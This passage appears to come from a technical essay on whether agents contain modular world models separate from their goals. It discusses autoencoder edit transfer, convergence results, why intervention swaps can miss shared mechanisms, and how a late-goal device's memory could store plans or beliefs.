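The researchers also trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, and transferred edits of one block from a reference network to four others. The edited outputs had a normalized squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. The researchers excluded six more networks because they reconstructed their inputs too poorly. The architecture separated the blocks from the start, though, and the theorem also takes them as given, so a researcher who doesn't know the blocks in advance still has to find them.

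Good performance doesn't reveal them either. Nayebi shows that tasks organized in blocks favor what the paper calls "informational modularity". But the paper's convergence result establishes only that two nearly optimal agents with minimal memories must draw the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to an invertible recoding. The factored and one-hot memories are recodings of each other, so this result cannot favor either.

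Even separate parts don't guarantee separate mechanisms. If two registers share a calculator, an experimenter can swap either register alone, and every swap will match the high-level model's prediction. But a fault in the calculator corrupts both beliefs, even though the high-level model has a separate rule for each, which suggests that one rule could fail alone. If the sensor on machine 2 were wired backwards, the one-hot memory would need new rules for all nine units, while a system with separate calculators would need only one rule changed.

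M\* fails in a stranger way, because one fault in the circuit looks like two coordinated faults in the model. If D1 always gives the wrong value, the output stays correct because nothing reads D1, but under the translation B1 and B2 are both wrong and their errors cancel out. To test for separate mechanisms, researchers therefore have to change a rule, by damaging or retraining part of the system, and check that the other rules stay the same.

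An agent's behavior can also fail to show which mechanisms operate in the world itself. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two components, X and Y, where X influences Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities would almost always fit Y influencing X equally well. An agent can pursue every goal optimally using those probabilities alone. It needs to know the direction of influence only to adapt when the environment changes.

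### A world model separate from goals

The late-goal device's memory can't depend on which goal the operator chooses, because the choice comes later. The world model may still not be separate from the goal, because the memory might store a plan, such as "bet at 0.3 but not at 0.7", instead of a belief. There are three such plans, one for each row of the first table, and they correspond one to one with the three posteriors. Wentworth's proof relies on this correspondence between posteriors and best strategies. No swap at the original thresholds can distinguish a stored plan from a stored belief.

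A new goal can distinguish the two devices. At a threshold of 0.97, a device should not bet even after two readings of 1. A device that stores 0.94 and compares it with the threshold correctly doesn't bet. A device that stores a plan has no entry for 0.97, and if it uses the entry for the nearest threshold, 0.7, it bets. The two memories contain the same information, so an engineer could correct the second device by changing only the part that reads the memory.

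That repair is possible only because the original pair of goals required the memory to keep all three posteriors separate. If the device had only ever used the threshold 0.3, a minimal memory would have merged 0.94 and 0.5, and no change to the part that reads it could then produce the right bets at 0.7. The memory doesn't depend on which goal arrives, but what it retains about the world depends on the range of goals it was built for.
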